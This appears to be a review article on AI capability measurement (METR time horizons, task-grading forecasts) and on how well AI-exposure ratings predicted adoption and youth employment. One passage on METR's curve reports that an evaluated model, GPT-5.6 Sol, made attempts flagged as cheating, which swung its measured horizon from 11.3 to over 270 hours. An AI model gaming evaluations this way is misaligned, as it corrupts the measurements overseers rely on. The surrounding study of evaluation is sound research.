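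Nguyen and Fithian also scored each AI's general ability on the tasks without using data on how long the tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI improves at these tasks, even where its hour figures are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential. *How to game the METR plot*, a more hostile critique, argues that a horizon may add little information to an ordinary accuracy score, and that a company could raise its horizon by training on the task topics, which are public.

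### Forecasts from the two curves

If the leading models keep improving at the same rate, Mertens and colleagues expect them to succeed on most of the survey's tasks by 2030 88 to 97 percent of the time at the lowest quality cut-off, 85 to 96 percent at average-worker quality, and 78 to 91 percent at better-than-average quality. The forecast is about capability, not adoption, and covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with.

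An April 2026 version of the study, with more than 17,000 grades on over 3,000 tasks, projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029. Subtracting 0.41 in log-odds to move the July projection back a year gives 83 to 96 percent. More than tripling the number of grades therefore made the estimate firmer without changing it much.

The newest model in the survey came out in August 2025. The trend covers less than two years and excludes every model from the past sixteen months, including much more capable agents. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, which now looks too confident. They reason that computing power and better algorithms may become harder to obtain, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study from November suggesting that AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

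Grading mistakes cap the recorded success rate, so they could also produce a false plateau near the end of the forecast. A recorded rate of 97 percent would require graders to reject no more than 3 percent of good answers. If the rate in a survey levels off at 90 percent around 2030, AI may have stopped improving, or graders may just be rejecting some good answers.

METR's curve has its own problems as a basis for forecasting. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth paths to METR's results for AIs up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. They diverge widely after that:

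| Growth path of the time horizon | One-month tasks at 50% success | 125-year tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The reanalysis also argued that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects those differences because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. The critic accepted that the reanalysis had originally described METR's method incorrectly. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Competent people using nearly the same data thus disagree by a factor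 of about twenty about what AI can do reliably, though they agree quite well about how fast it is improving.

The data are weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

How METR labels an attempt can matter more than how long the task is. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts it had flagged as cheating. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. At one doubling every four months, the difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

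*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Horizons kept growing exponentially on work that a program can check, but the models were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

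These results support the idea that how work is checked matters, but they don't settle whether judgment tasks have a flat curve. AI could do worse on them at every task length, which would lower the curve without changing its slope. METR's earlier tests on understanding videos are closer to the MIT finding. Nguyen and Fithian report that the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI's success on those tests, and that METR questioned whether a time horizon made sense for such tasks.

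The research group Epoch AI has tried newer models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The MIT graders' lowest cut-off is much easier to meet, since an answer passes if a manager could use it as it is. Models can fail Epoch's test for years while steadily passing more of MIT's tasks, so the year one meets Epoch's standard may look like a sudden jump.

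## Which ratings predicted where AI is used

Epoch's staff and the MIT graders judged how well AI does a piece of work. To find out whether people use AI for that kind of work, researchers mainly have three sources: conversations with Anthropic's Claude, conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and surveys of workers. Each has its own cut-offs or gaps, so a rating can match one source well and another badly.

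### How Anthropic decides that a task is covered

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built the Anthropic measure, which they call observed exposure. They started from conversations that Clio, an automated tool, had matched to O*NET tasks. Anthropic first used Clio this way on about a million conversations.

Each task then has to pass two tests. It needs at least 100 observations of work use in data from August and November 2025, and it needs a score of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. A task that fails either test gets a coverage of 0. A task that passes both gets

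coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of the use that is automated)

Use is automated if the person hands the task to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. Anthropic also treats every request that a company's own software sends to Claude as automated. An occupation's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each one takes.

Suppose a task appears in 300 work conversations, 40 percent of them automated, and in 200 requests from companies' software, all counted as automated. The automated share is (120 + 200) / 500, or 0.64, so the task's coverage is 0.82. With 99 observations, the same task would have a coverage of 0.

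No task can have a coverage score between 0 and 0.5. If use of Claude for a task grew steadily from 50 observations to 150, the task's coverage would stay at 0, then jump to at least 0.5. Further growth to 150,000 observations wouldn't raise it unless more of the use became automated. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of the tasks in their sample have any coverage, and that half of those score 0.91 or more. In practice, observed exposure is therefore close to a yes-or-no label, and like such a label, it tends to turn gradual growth into jumps.

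Whether a task reaches the cut-off of 100 observations also depends on how many people do it. A task done by 20,000 people needs five times as much use per worker as one done by 100,000. Because 100 observations are about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, the data must contain about 4 million observations. If Anthropic keeps drawing samples of that size, a task's count will reflect its share of Claude use, so no task's coverage would rise if everyone used Claude twice as much.

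Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step". When they made many of these calls differently, the ranking of jobs hardly changed. That is reassuring about the ranking but not about the level of coverage, which people quote when they say that Claude covers 33 percent of the work in computer jobs.

### A yardstick built partly from the 2023 scores

Observed exposure is a biased test of the 2023 scores because it counts a task as covered only if its 2023 score is at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated 0 has zero coverage no matter how much people use Claude for it, so comparing the two measures can't reveal uses that the 2023 scores failed to predict.

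The test that Mouchel and colleagues ran shows how much this helps. They compared ratings on 3,391 tasks that they had kept out of the fitting, of which 257 had some coverage. The AUC of the 2023 scores, which reflects how often a covered task ranks above an uncovered one, was 0.766. But 1,528 of the 3,134 uncovered tasks had a 2023 score of 0, and every covered task beats those automatically. Among the other 1,606, which the 2023 scores call feasible, the AUC was only 0.543. Putting the two groups together gives

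0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.543 = 0.766

Almost all of the apparent success of the 2023 scores comes from separating tasks rated 0 from the rest. Tossing a coin for every feasible task would have given an AUC of 0.744.

Some of that success is real. Massenkoff and McCrory report that tasks with a 2023 score of 0 account for only 3 percent of Claude use, so most of the automatic wins would probably have been wins anyway. But the AUC also depends on how many tasks make up that 3 percent. If 30 of the 1,528 tasks had enough use to pass the cut-off, and Anthropic counted them, the AUC of the 2023 scores would drop to about 0.71.

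The filter hurts newer ratings in two ways. If a newer rating moves a task down to 0 and people do use Claude for it, this counts as a mistake. If it moves a task up from 0, the data can't show that it was right. Mouchel and colleagues moved 170 occupation-task pairs up from 0 and could not check them against Claude use.

The 2023 scores also do poorly at distinguishing tasks that a language model could speed up alone (E1) from tasks that need extra software (E2 or E3). Counts published by Mouchel and colleagues imply that about 19 percent of E1 tasks have some coverage, compared with 15 percent of E2 and E3 tasks. Yet Massenkoff and McCrory also find that E1 tasks account for 68 percent of Claude use. Both results can hold if a few E1 tasks, such as writing code, draw a very large number of conversations. Observed exposure treats those tasks almost the same as a task that barely reaches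 100 conversations.

### Whose conversations the logs contain

In 2025, Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft published a similar measure that matches Copilot conversations to the work activities of occupations. Like the Claude data, it shows what people did with AI at a larger scale than any survey could, but it covers only people who chose that product.

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares AI users with the workforce. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52 percent of use through the enterprise channel. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do.

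Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment to get its representation on the platform. In the consumer product, representation is about 9.4 for computer jobs and about 0.08 for food preparation jobs. A score based on conversation shares mixes how much AI can help an occupation with how many people in that occupation are on the platform. Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing the score by the representation.

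Ranking occupations by platform data sent 39 percent of a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund to occupations that the corrected ranking didn't identify as exposed.

The correction probably goes too far for some jobs. Programmers may be overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude helps them more than it helps most people, and dividing by their representation removes that real difference along with the bias. The correction also applies less directly to Anthropic's own measure, observed exposure. Yin and Ogut tested a version that weights the 2023 scores by conversation shares, whereas in observed exposure a task with a million conversations counts no more than one with a hundred. The skew in users still affects which tasks reach a hundred.

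Matching conversations to tasks also introduces error. Bick, Blandin and colleagues point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that an O*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular job. A tool that reads a conversation usually can't see the person's occupation. If a paralegal and a grant writer each ask a chatbot to tighten a paragraph, the two conversations may look the same, although one is part of drafting legal documents and the other is part of preparing funding proposals.

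The tools therefore tend to match conversations to tasks with generic names. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, compared with 22 percent in a survey of workers.

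The conversations don't contain enough information to support such fine task labels, so the logs look precise about tasks but mostly record basic activities such as writing. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by basic activity instead. They compared task-level use in the three sets of logs and their own survey, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

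### Asking workers

Their survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, is a national online survey of the American labor market. Workers first give their detailed occupation. They then see the ten most important work activities that O*NET lists for that occupation and mark the ones that are a regular part of their job. Finally, they mark the activities for which they have used generative AI. Bick and colleagues asked these questions in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

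The result is an adoption rate, the share of people doing a task who use AI for it. Chat logs can't provide this because they leave out people who don't use the product. The survey also covers every AI product.

The survey measure of adoption has weaknesses too. Someone who tried AI once on a task may give the same answer as someone who relies on it daily, so each worker's answer is again a yes-or-no label. The survey lists only ten activities, and many occupations have few respondents. With 20 respondents and a true adoption rate of 45 percent, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so an occupation could easily appear at 35 or 55 percent by chance. Errors like these lower the correlation between measured adoption and any exposure score, even a perfect one.

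Bick and colleagues found the highest adoption in business, finance, computer and other professional and management jobs, and in tasks such as analyzing data, interpreting information and writing. Adoption was lowest in personal services and in tasks that require manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. The exposure scores they used explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks, depending on the score.

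### What a finer scale adds

Mouchel and colleagues rounded the combined scores of their seven models to three values. Scores up to 0.25 became 0, scores of at least 0.75 became 1, and the rest became 0.5. After rounding, the scores' lead over the 2023 scores across all tasks was no longer statistically significant. The table shows how much of the lead remained and includes results for the tasks rated feasible in the 2023 scores.

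| Scores | All tasks | All tasks, rounded | Feasible tasks | Feasible tasks, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| No context, equal weights | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.821 | 0.788 | 0.670 | 0.639 |
| Context, equal weights | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.618 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.642 | 0.626 |

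Across all tasks, rounding removes at least 60 percent of the lead over the 2023 scores in every version, and all of it in the two versions with context. Among tasks already rated feasible in the 2023 scores, rounding removes half of the lead in one version and between a sixth and a quarter in the other three, and the remaining lead is statistically significant. The finer scale therefore explains most or all of the lead on the full list, but at most half of it on the harder problem of telling feasible tasks apart.

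The finer scale does add information, though. Breaking ties at random would leave the AUC the same on average, so the seven models' ratings must differ more often on tasks that people use Claude for than on tasks they don't. One example is critical care nurses' documentation of medical histories, which people do use Claude for. Its calibrated score with context is 0.20, because only a minority of the models rated AI as able to halve the time. The fine scale ranks it above the tasks that every model rated 0, but rounding ties it with them.

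Such cases are common. The calibrated version with context rounds 304 of the 1,288 covered tasks down to 0, but all seven models agreed on 0 for only 46 of them. Many of the tasks rounded down involve some writing within a job that is mostly something else, such as recommending products to customers or giving chemistry lectures.

Mouchel and colleagues also ran a test without Claude data. It used labels from Tomlinson and colleagues, who had GPT-5 sort O*NET tasks into physical and non-physical and checked the results against human judgments. A good exposure score should rank the non-physical tasks higher. On this test, the 2023 scores had an AUC of 0.815 and the four versions had AUCs between 0.866 and 0.915. After rounding, three of the four stayed ahead of the 2023 scores, but the calibrated version with context fell to 0.767. Fitting the scores to one company's users had pushed much office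 work below the cut-off.

Across occupations, the version with context calibrated to Claude use explains 47 percent of the variation in observed exposure (a correlation of 0.686), and the 2023 scores explain 41 percent (0.640). The lead in correlation is small, with a 95 percent interval from 0.009 to 0.081, but it remained when Mouchel and colleagues recalculated each occupation's score with weights fitted only to other occupations' tasks. With equal weights, the scores with context have a correlation of 0.662, and chance could explain that smaller lead. Both versions with context stay ahead of the 2023 scores whatever credit the middle classes get.

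Henseke and colleagues avoided the filter problem by comparing their scores with British workers' own reports of AI use. The reports came from the Skills and Employment Survey of 2023–24, which asked people whether they use software with artificial intelligence at work. The scores predicted AI use with an AUC of 0.685 when a model chose one class per task, as in the 2023 rubric. The AUC rose to 0.725 when the same model gave a probability for each class, a statistically significant difference.

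Raising the required time saving from 25 to 50 percent cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent, but it hardly changed how the jobs ranked or how well the scores predicted AI use.

The researchers' assumption about unrated work affected accuracy more than either choice did, so a wrong assumption can do more harm than a coarse rating scale. The survey's 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours. Henseke and colleagues treat them as typical of the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.72. Assuming that AI can't help with any of the remaining time lowers the AUC to 0.66, and assuming that AI can help with all of it lowers the AUC to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

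### Levels, changes and hindsight

Dominski and colleagues compared several kinds of score with adoption rates from the survey by Bick and colleagues, using the 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents. Adoption averaged 45 percent and ranged from 5 to 87 percent.

| Measure | Correlation with adoption | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Level: machine learning before chatbots | −0.01 | 0% |
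| Level: chatbots | 0.40 | 16% |
| Level: reasoning models | 0.57 | 33% |
| Level: agents | 0.57 | 32% |
| Change: before chatbots to agents | 0.71 | 51% |
| Change: before chatbots to reasoning models | 0.74 | 55% |
| Change: chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 | 60% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit for extra software | 0.73 | 54% |
| Felten and colleagues, language-model version | 0.70 | 48% |

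The change in an occupation's score predicts adoption better than the score itself. Dominski and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of technology involved. Suppose one occupation scored 25 before chatbots and another scored 5, and both score 45 for agents. Generative AI added 20 points to the first and 40 to the second. The change leaves out the points from before chatbots. Those points help little in predicting whether workers now use a chatbot, because earlier machine learning needed specialists and didn't spread widely.

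The step from chatbots to reasoning models may be the best predictor of where AI is used, partly because of timing. Reasoning models came into wide use in January 2025, shortly before the survey rounds, and agents did in January 2026, partway through them.

The comparison with the older scores gives less support to fine labels. GPT-4 rated only whole tasks in 2023, yet its labels track adoption about as well as the changes in the subtask scores do. With 141 occupations, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.80, and all three correlations for changes fall inside it. Dominski and colleagues also rated whole tasks, and those scores tracked adoption only slightly less well than their subtask scores.

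The 2023 scores also have the advantage of being a real forecast, because Eloundou and colleagues published them more than two years before the survey rounds. Dominski and colleagues used models released long after people had started to use chatbots at work, and those models may have learned from their training data in which jobs people were using AI. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models news articles dated up to June 2026, then tested the ratings on Claude use from August and November 2025. They also fitted two of their four versions to that use. The newer ratings may well describe better what AI can do now, but a correlation with use that had already happened is weaker evidence of foresight than the same correlation for a score from 2023.

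Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities seem to have poorly predicted where people would use generative AI. Henseke and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.58 between those probabilities and their own index, which does predict reported use. Jobs that the 2013 classifier rated among the most likely to be automated, such as routine manual and service work, tend to rank near the bottom for exposure to language models. Frey and Osborne were forecasting a different technology, so this doesn't show that their labels were wrong about robots.

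### Desk work and software

A score could predict AI use without containing any information about AI, because people who work at desks use more software of every kind, including AI. Rai found that the 2023 GPT-4 scores correlate at 0.70 with an index of the thinking a job requires and at −0.83 with an index of manual work. For the index by Felten and colleagues, the figures are 0.85 and −0.91. Lambert and Schindler argued in 2026 that measures of AI exposure also reflect remote work and other software.

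Henseke and colleagues tested this with a survey that asks about four technologies. Their index should predict the use of AI software but not automated machinery. The table shows the difference in the probability of using each technology between two workers in the same broad occupational group who are 50 percentiles apart on the index.

| Technology | Difference in probability of use |
|---|---|
| Automated machinery | −0.037 (not significant) |
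| Software that simplifies complex mental tasks | 0.178 |
| Information-sharing technology | 0.239 |
| Software with AI | 0.226 |
| Software with AI, after controlling for the other three | 0.149 |

As the desk-work objection implies, the index predicts the use of information-sharing technology about as well as it predicts the use of AI. Controlling for the other technologies removes about a third of the link with AI use. The remaining link is significant for all nine raters and ranges from 0.128 to 0.161.

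The controls could remove part of the real connection between exposure and AI use, because some software that simplifies mental tasks contains AI and a worker might reasonably report it under both questions. They could also remove too little, because three questions about technology can't capture everything that sets desk jobs apart, such as how much freedom people have to choose their own tools.

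Workers and language models might also share a mistaken idea of what AI is good for. Public discussion could make a model rate problem solving as highly exposed, and make a worker more likely to describe problem-solving software as AI. Henseke and colleagues reasoned that if this explained the link, the index should do worse on questions that don't mention AI, but it did no worse on information sharing. That result is evidence against a shared misconception, though it also supports the desk-work objection.

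A better test of the desk-work objection is whether a score can predict which desk tasks AI is used for. The tasks rated feasible in 2023 are largely office tasks, and among these the 2023 scores did little better than guessing. Mouchel and colleagues' finer scores did better but are still far from ranking the tasks reliably.

Henseke and colleagues also compared tasks within each occupational group, using 630 clusters of Claude conversations matched to the survey's activities. Activities ranked 50 percentile points higher on their exposure index tended to rank about 25 points higher in Claude traffic. Differences between office and manual occupations can't explain this pattern, although differences between physical and desk activities within one occupation could still explain some of it.

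Use also grew more in the jobs ranked as more exposed. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the predicted share of British workers using AI software rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. In the least exposed fifth it went from 9 to 7 percent, which isn't a significant change.

### Costs, wages and the people who don't use AI

Even a perfect rating of what AI can do would not show whether using it is worthwhile. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, compared well-known exposure scores with AI use reported in a representative survey of German employees and found only a weak relationship. Exposure alone explained 14 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations, while a model that added costs and wages explained almost 60 percent.

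They treat adoption as a question of comparative advantage, or how productive AI is for what it costs to use, compared with how productive the worker is for what they are paid. They estimate workers' productivity relative to pay, convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and infer the cost of using AI for each task from where people have adopted it.

The halving rule can give a task the same score in two jobs even when AI is worth using in only one of them. As a simplified example, suppose AI saves half an hour on a one-hour task, and checking the output, protecting confidential data and paying for the software together cost $15 per use. For a worker who costs $60 an hour, AI saves $30 of labor and is worth using. For a worker who costs $20 an hour, it saves $10, which is less than the cost of using it.

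Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the costs from adoption itself, so the model behind the 60 percent already uses some of the information it is meant to explain. It shows that costs and wages can account for much of the pattern, but a forecaster in 2023 couldn't have known those costs. The 2023 scores explain about half of the variation across American occupations in the table above, so the 14 percent isn't a general figure, though the two results come from different countries and surveys. Still, the exposure model and the comparative-advantage model produced substantially different results for about 30 percent of German workers.

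Bick and colleagues found gaps between exposure scores and adoption that are consistent with cost and workers' freedom to choose affecting AI use. Clerical and administrative jobs have low adoption relative to their exposure scores, which they suggest may reflect modest technical skills and rules about compliance and privacy. Low wages could also contribute. Jobs with low scores but high adoption tend to give workers a lot of autonomy.

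Some individual mismatches between exposure and adoption are large. Dominski and colleagues give software developers and web developers almost the same increase in exposure, 57 and 56 points, but reported adoption is 79 percent among software developers and 43 percent among web developers. A group that includes cafeteria attendants and bartenders' helpers gained 9 points and has an adoption rate of 35 percent. Small samples may account for part of this, since the cut-off for inclusion is only 20 respondents.

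Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. This limits how well any label for a task or an occupation can predict whether a particular worker uses AI, because everyone who does the work gets the same score. If all we know is that 45 percent of the workers in an occupation use AI, the best guess for each worker is that they don't, and that guess is right only 55 percent of the time.

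## Which ratings predicted changes in automation and employment

A rating that predicts where people use AI may not predict what happens to their jobs. The oldest ratings are the easiest to check because much of the period they covered has passed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected that machines could take over the high-risk jobs within a decade or two.

### High-risk jobs after 2013

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with employment growth in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. They tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly, because the probabilities weren't forecasts of job losses, and they gave larger occupations more weight.

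| Information used | Variation in job growth explained |
|---|---|
| High risk or not (cut-off of 0.7) | 1.2% |
| Exact probability | 2.4% |
| Four groups: routine or not, manual or mental | 8.2% |
| Exact probability and the four groups | 8.4% |

Employment rose by 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 10.9 percent in the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The exact probability has a statistically significant link with slower growth. It explains little of the variation in growth, but twice as much as a yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 0.7. The cut-off also changes the share of workers counted as high-risk, which Coelli and Borland calculate as 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7 and 31 percent with 0.9.

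An older classification of occupations predicted job growth better than the 2013 probabilities did. Following the 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, economists sort occupations into four groups by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. The probabilities contained some information about job growth, but they added almost nothing once Coelli and Borland took these groups into account.

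Some individual scores look bad in hindsight. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

The OECD, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found a similar pattern across 21 countries. Over roughly a decade, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs, and total employment grew in every country. On average, the ratings correctly predicted which jobs would grow more slowly, but reading "high risk" as a forecast of job losses would have been wrong.

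The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) looked at 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than total employment. The table shows some of these occupations, along with the growth BLS had projected for them.

| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
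| All occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Personal financial advisors | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The forecast for telemarketers was right, and the one for interpreters was wrong, at least by 2018. The total shows neither result because customer service's gain of about 720,000 jobs outweighed the combined loss of about 350,000 in telemarketing and programming. The agency lists programmers and telemarketers among the jobs that older computing technology had probably affected, so even the correct forecasts aren't good evidence about AI.

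### Reports of how automated jobs are

Employment is an indirect sign of automation, but O*NET also collects reports of how automated each job is. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 of these reports, covering 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019, to test two vulnerability scores. According to Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, studies of these reports have used Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the 2018 ratings of suitability for machine learning.

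The two scores, together with pay and employment, explained about 15 percent of the variation in reported automation. The 25 most useful of 251 ordinary O*NET job features explained about 55 percent, and the scores added little to them. According to Hanson's *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, the best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, which applies more to assembly lines than to chatbots.

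Choosing the best 25 of 251 features inflates the result, because some will fit by luck. But the 25 best of 251 meaningless features would explain only about 7 percent of the variation in 1,505 reports, so luck can't account for most of the gap. A more serious concern is that the features and the automation reports come from the same database. Someone who describes a job as machine-paced may also be quick to call it automated.

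Scholl and Hanson found no significant change over the two decades in the average level of reported automation, or in which features predicted it. Jobs became more suitable for automation, enough to raise the predicted level by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson acknowledges that the standards people used in their reports may have drifted. If people in 2019 expected more of a machine before calling a job "highly automated", automation could have risen a lot while the reports stayed flat.

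They also found no systematic changes in pay or employment in jobs whose automation increased, and concluded that there was no evidence yet of an automation revolution. That was a reasonable reading in 2019, but it is little help in judging forecasts of what came next. Many of the reports are older than the scores, so the exercise mostly tested whether judgments about future automation matched automation that had already happened.

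Epoch AI's review found little agreement between the ratings that focus on AI. In the pair that agreed most, one rating explained 8 percent of the variation in the other. Yet when Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used three of these ratings to study job advertisements, all three gave similar results. Companies more exposed to AI hired more people for AI roles and fewer for exposed roles, although this result was less robust with the machine-learning suitability ratings. Each rating may capture a different part of AI's effect, or all three may identify companies that were changing their workforces anyway.

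### Young workers since ChatGPT

Generative AI provides a better test, because Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings only a few months after ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) matched these ratings to records from ADP, a large American payroll company, sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, and followed employment month by month. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. This estimate compares workers within the same firm, so a bad year for one employer can't explain it. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

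They also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work from those where people mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew where use was most collaborative. A plain exposure score would not show this difference because it treats both kinds of use alike.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the study to June 2026, and the headline is now 19 percent. The calculation behind it is simple. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and risen by about 10 percent in the other three, and

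1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from regressions that adjusted for firm-level shocks, so they aren't comparable with the current one. On the current measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months. Comparing the headline figures would overstate the rise as six points.

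The size of the gap also depends on where researchers divide exposed from unexposed work. Suppose young workers' employment in five equally large groups changed by +12, +10, +8, −6 and −16 percent, from the least exposed to the most. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the study's averages of +10 for the three least exposed groups and −11 for the two most exposed.

| Groups counted as exposed | Change, exposed | Change, everyone else | Gap |
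|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −16% | +6% | 21% |
| Top two fifths | −11% | +10% | 19% |
| Top three fifths | −5% | +11% | 14% |

Dividing occupations into fifths uses only their ranking, so a rater that scores everything too high doesn't change the gap between fifths. For the same reason, a forecaster can't use the gap to learn how much exposure it takes to affect hiring.

Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement and attribute the decline in young workers' employment mostly to reduced hiring.

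The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, which could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI affects graduates because it does graduate work. The gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and about 30 percent of its records lack a job title, though the researchers filled in some of these from the same worker's other records.

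In their favor, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears among young workers but not experienced workers in the same jobs. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas note, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers.

In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues grouped occupations into fifths by exposure and found larger early-career employment declines in the more exposed fifths at big firms in both the United States and the European Union. The declines were much less uniform across individual occupations, so the average for a fifth hides which occupations are responsible. In the United States, the contraction linked to exposure was concentrated in large, highly exposed occupational groups, while in Europe it had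 more to do with entry-level positions.

The exposure scores come from the tone of news coverage about AI and particular kinds of work. If journalists had already reported layoffs in an occupation, its score may partly reflect the job losses it is supposed to explain.

### Trouble that started before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, question whether AI caused the decline. They used state records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad job groups claims unemployment insurance. Workers in exposed groups normally claim much less often than others. That gap started to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and the risk in the most exposed groups then leveled off instead of rising faster.

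Studies that compare outcomes before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without accounting for interest rates could mistake the effect of those rates for the effect of AI. The US central bank started raising rates eight months before the release, and the gap between exposed and unexposed groups closed as rates rose. When Frank and colleagues leave interest rates out of their model, exposure seems to have had a large effect after ChatGPT. When they include them, exposure after ChatGPT adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the variation explained.

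This finding weakens the payroll study less than it seems to, because people claim unemployment insurance after losing a job, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim.

The 22 groups are also very coarse. Office and administrative support, for example, includes both customer service representatives, whose numbers rose 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, and ticket and reservation agents, whose numbers fell 21 percent. An effect confined to a few occupations could disappear in a group average.

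Frank and colleagues separately studied graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT. This is a stronger challenge to the payroll study because it concerns hiring. But the job records end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI added to the problem in 2025 and 2026, when AI agents came into use and the payroll gap widened.

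Both sides could be right about different periods. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it among young workers. The evidence so far doesn't establish this, but it would explain why the break is hard to date.

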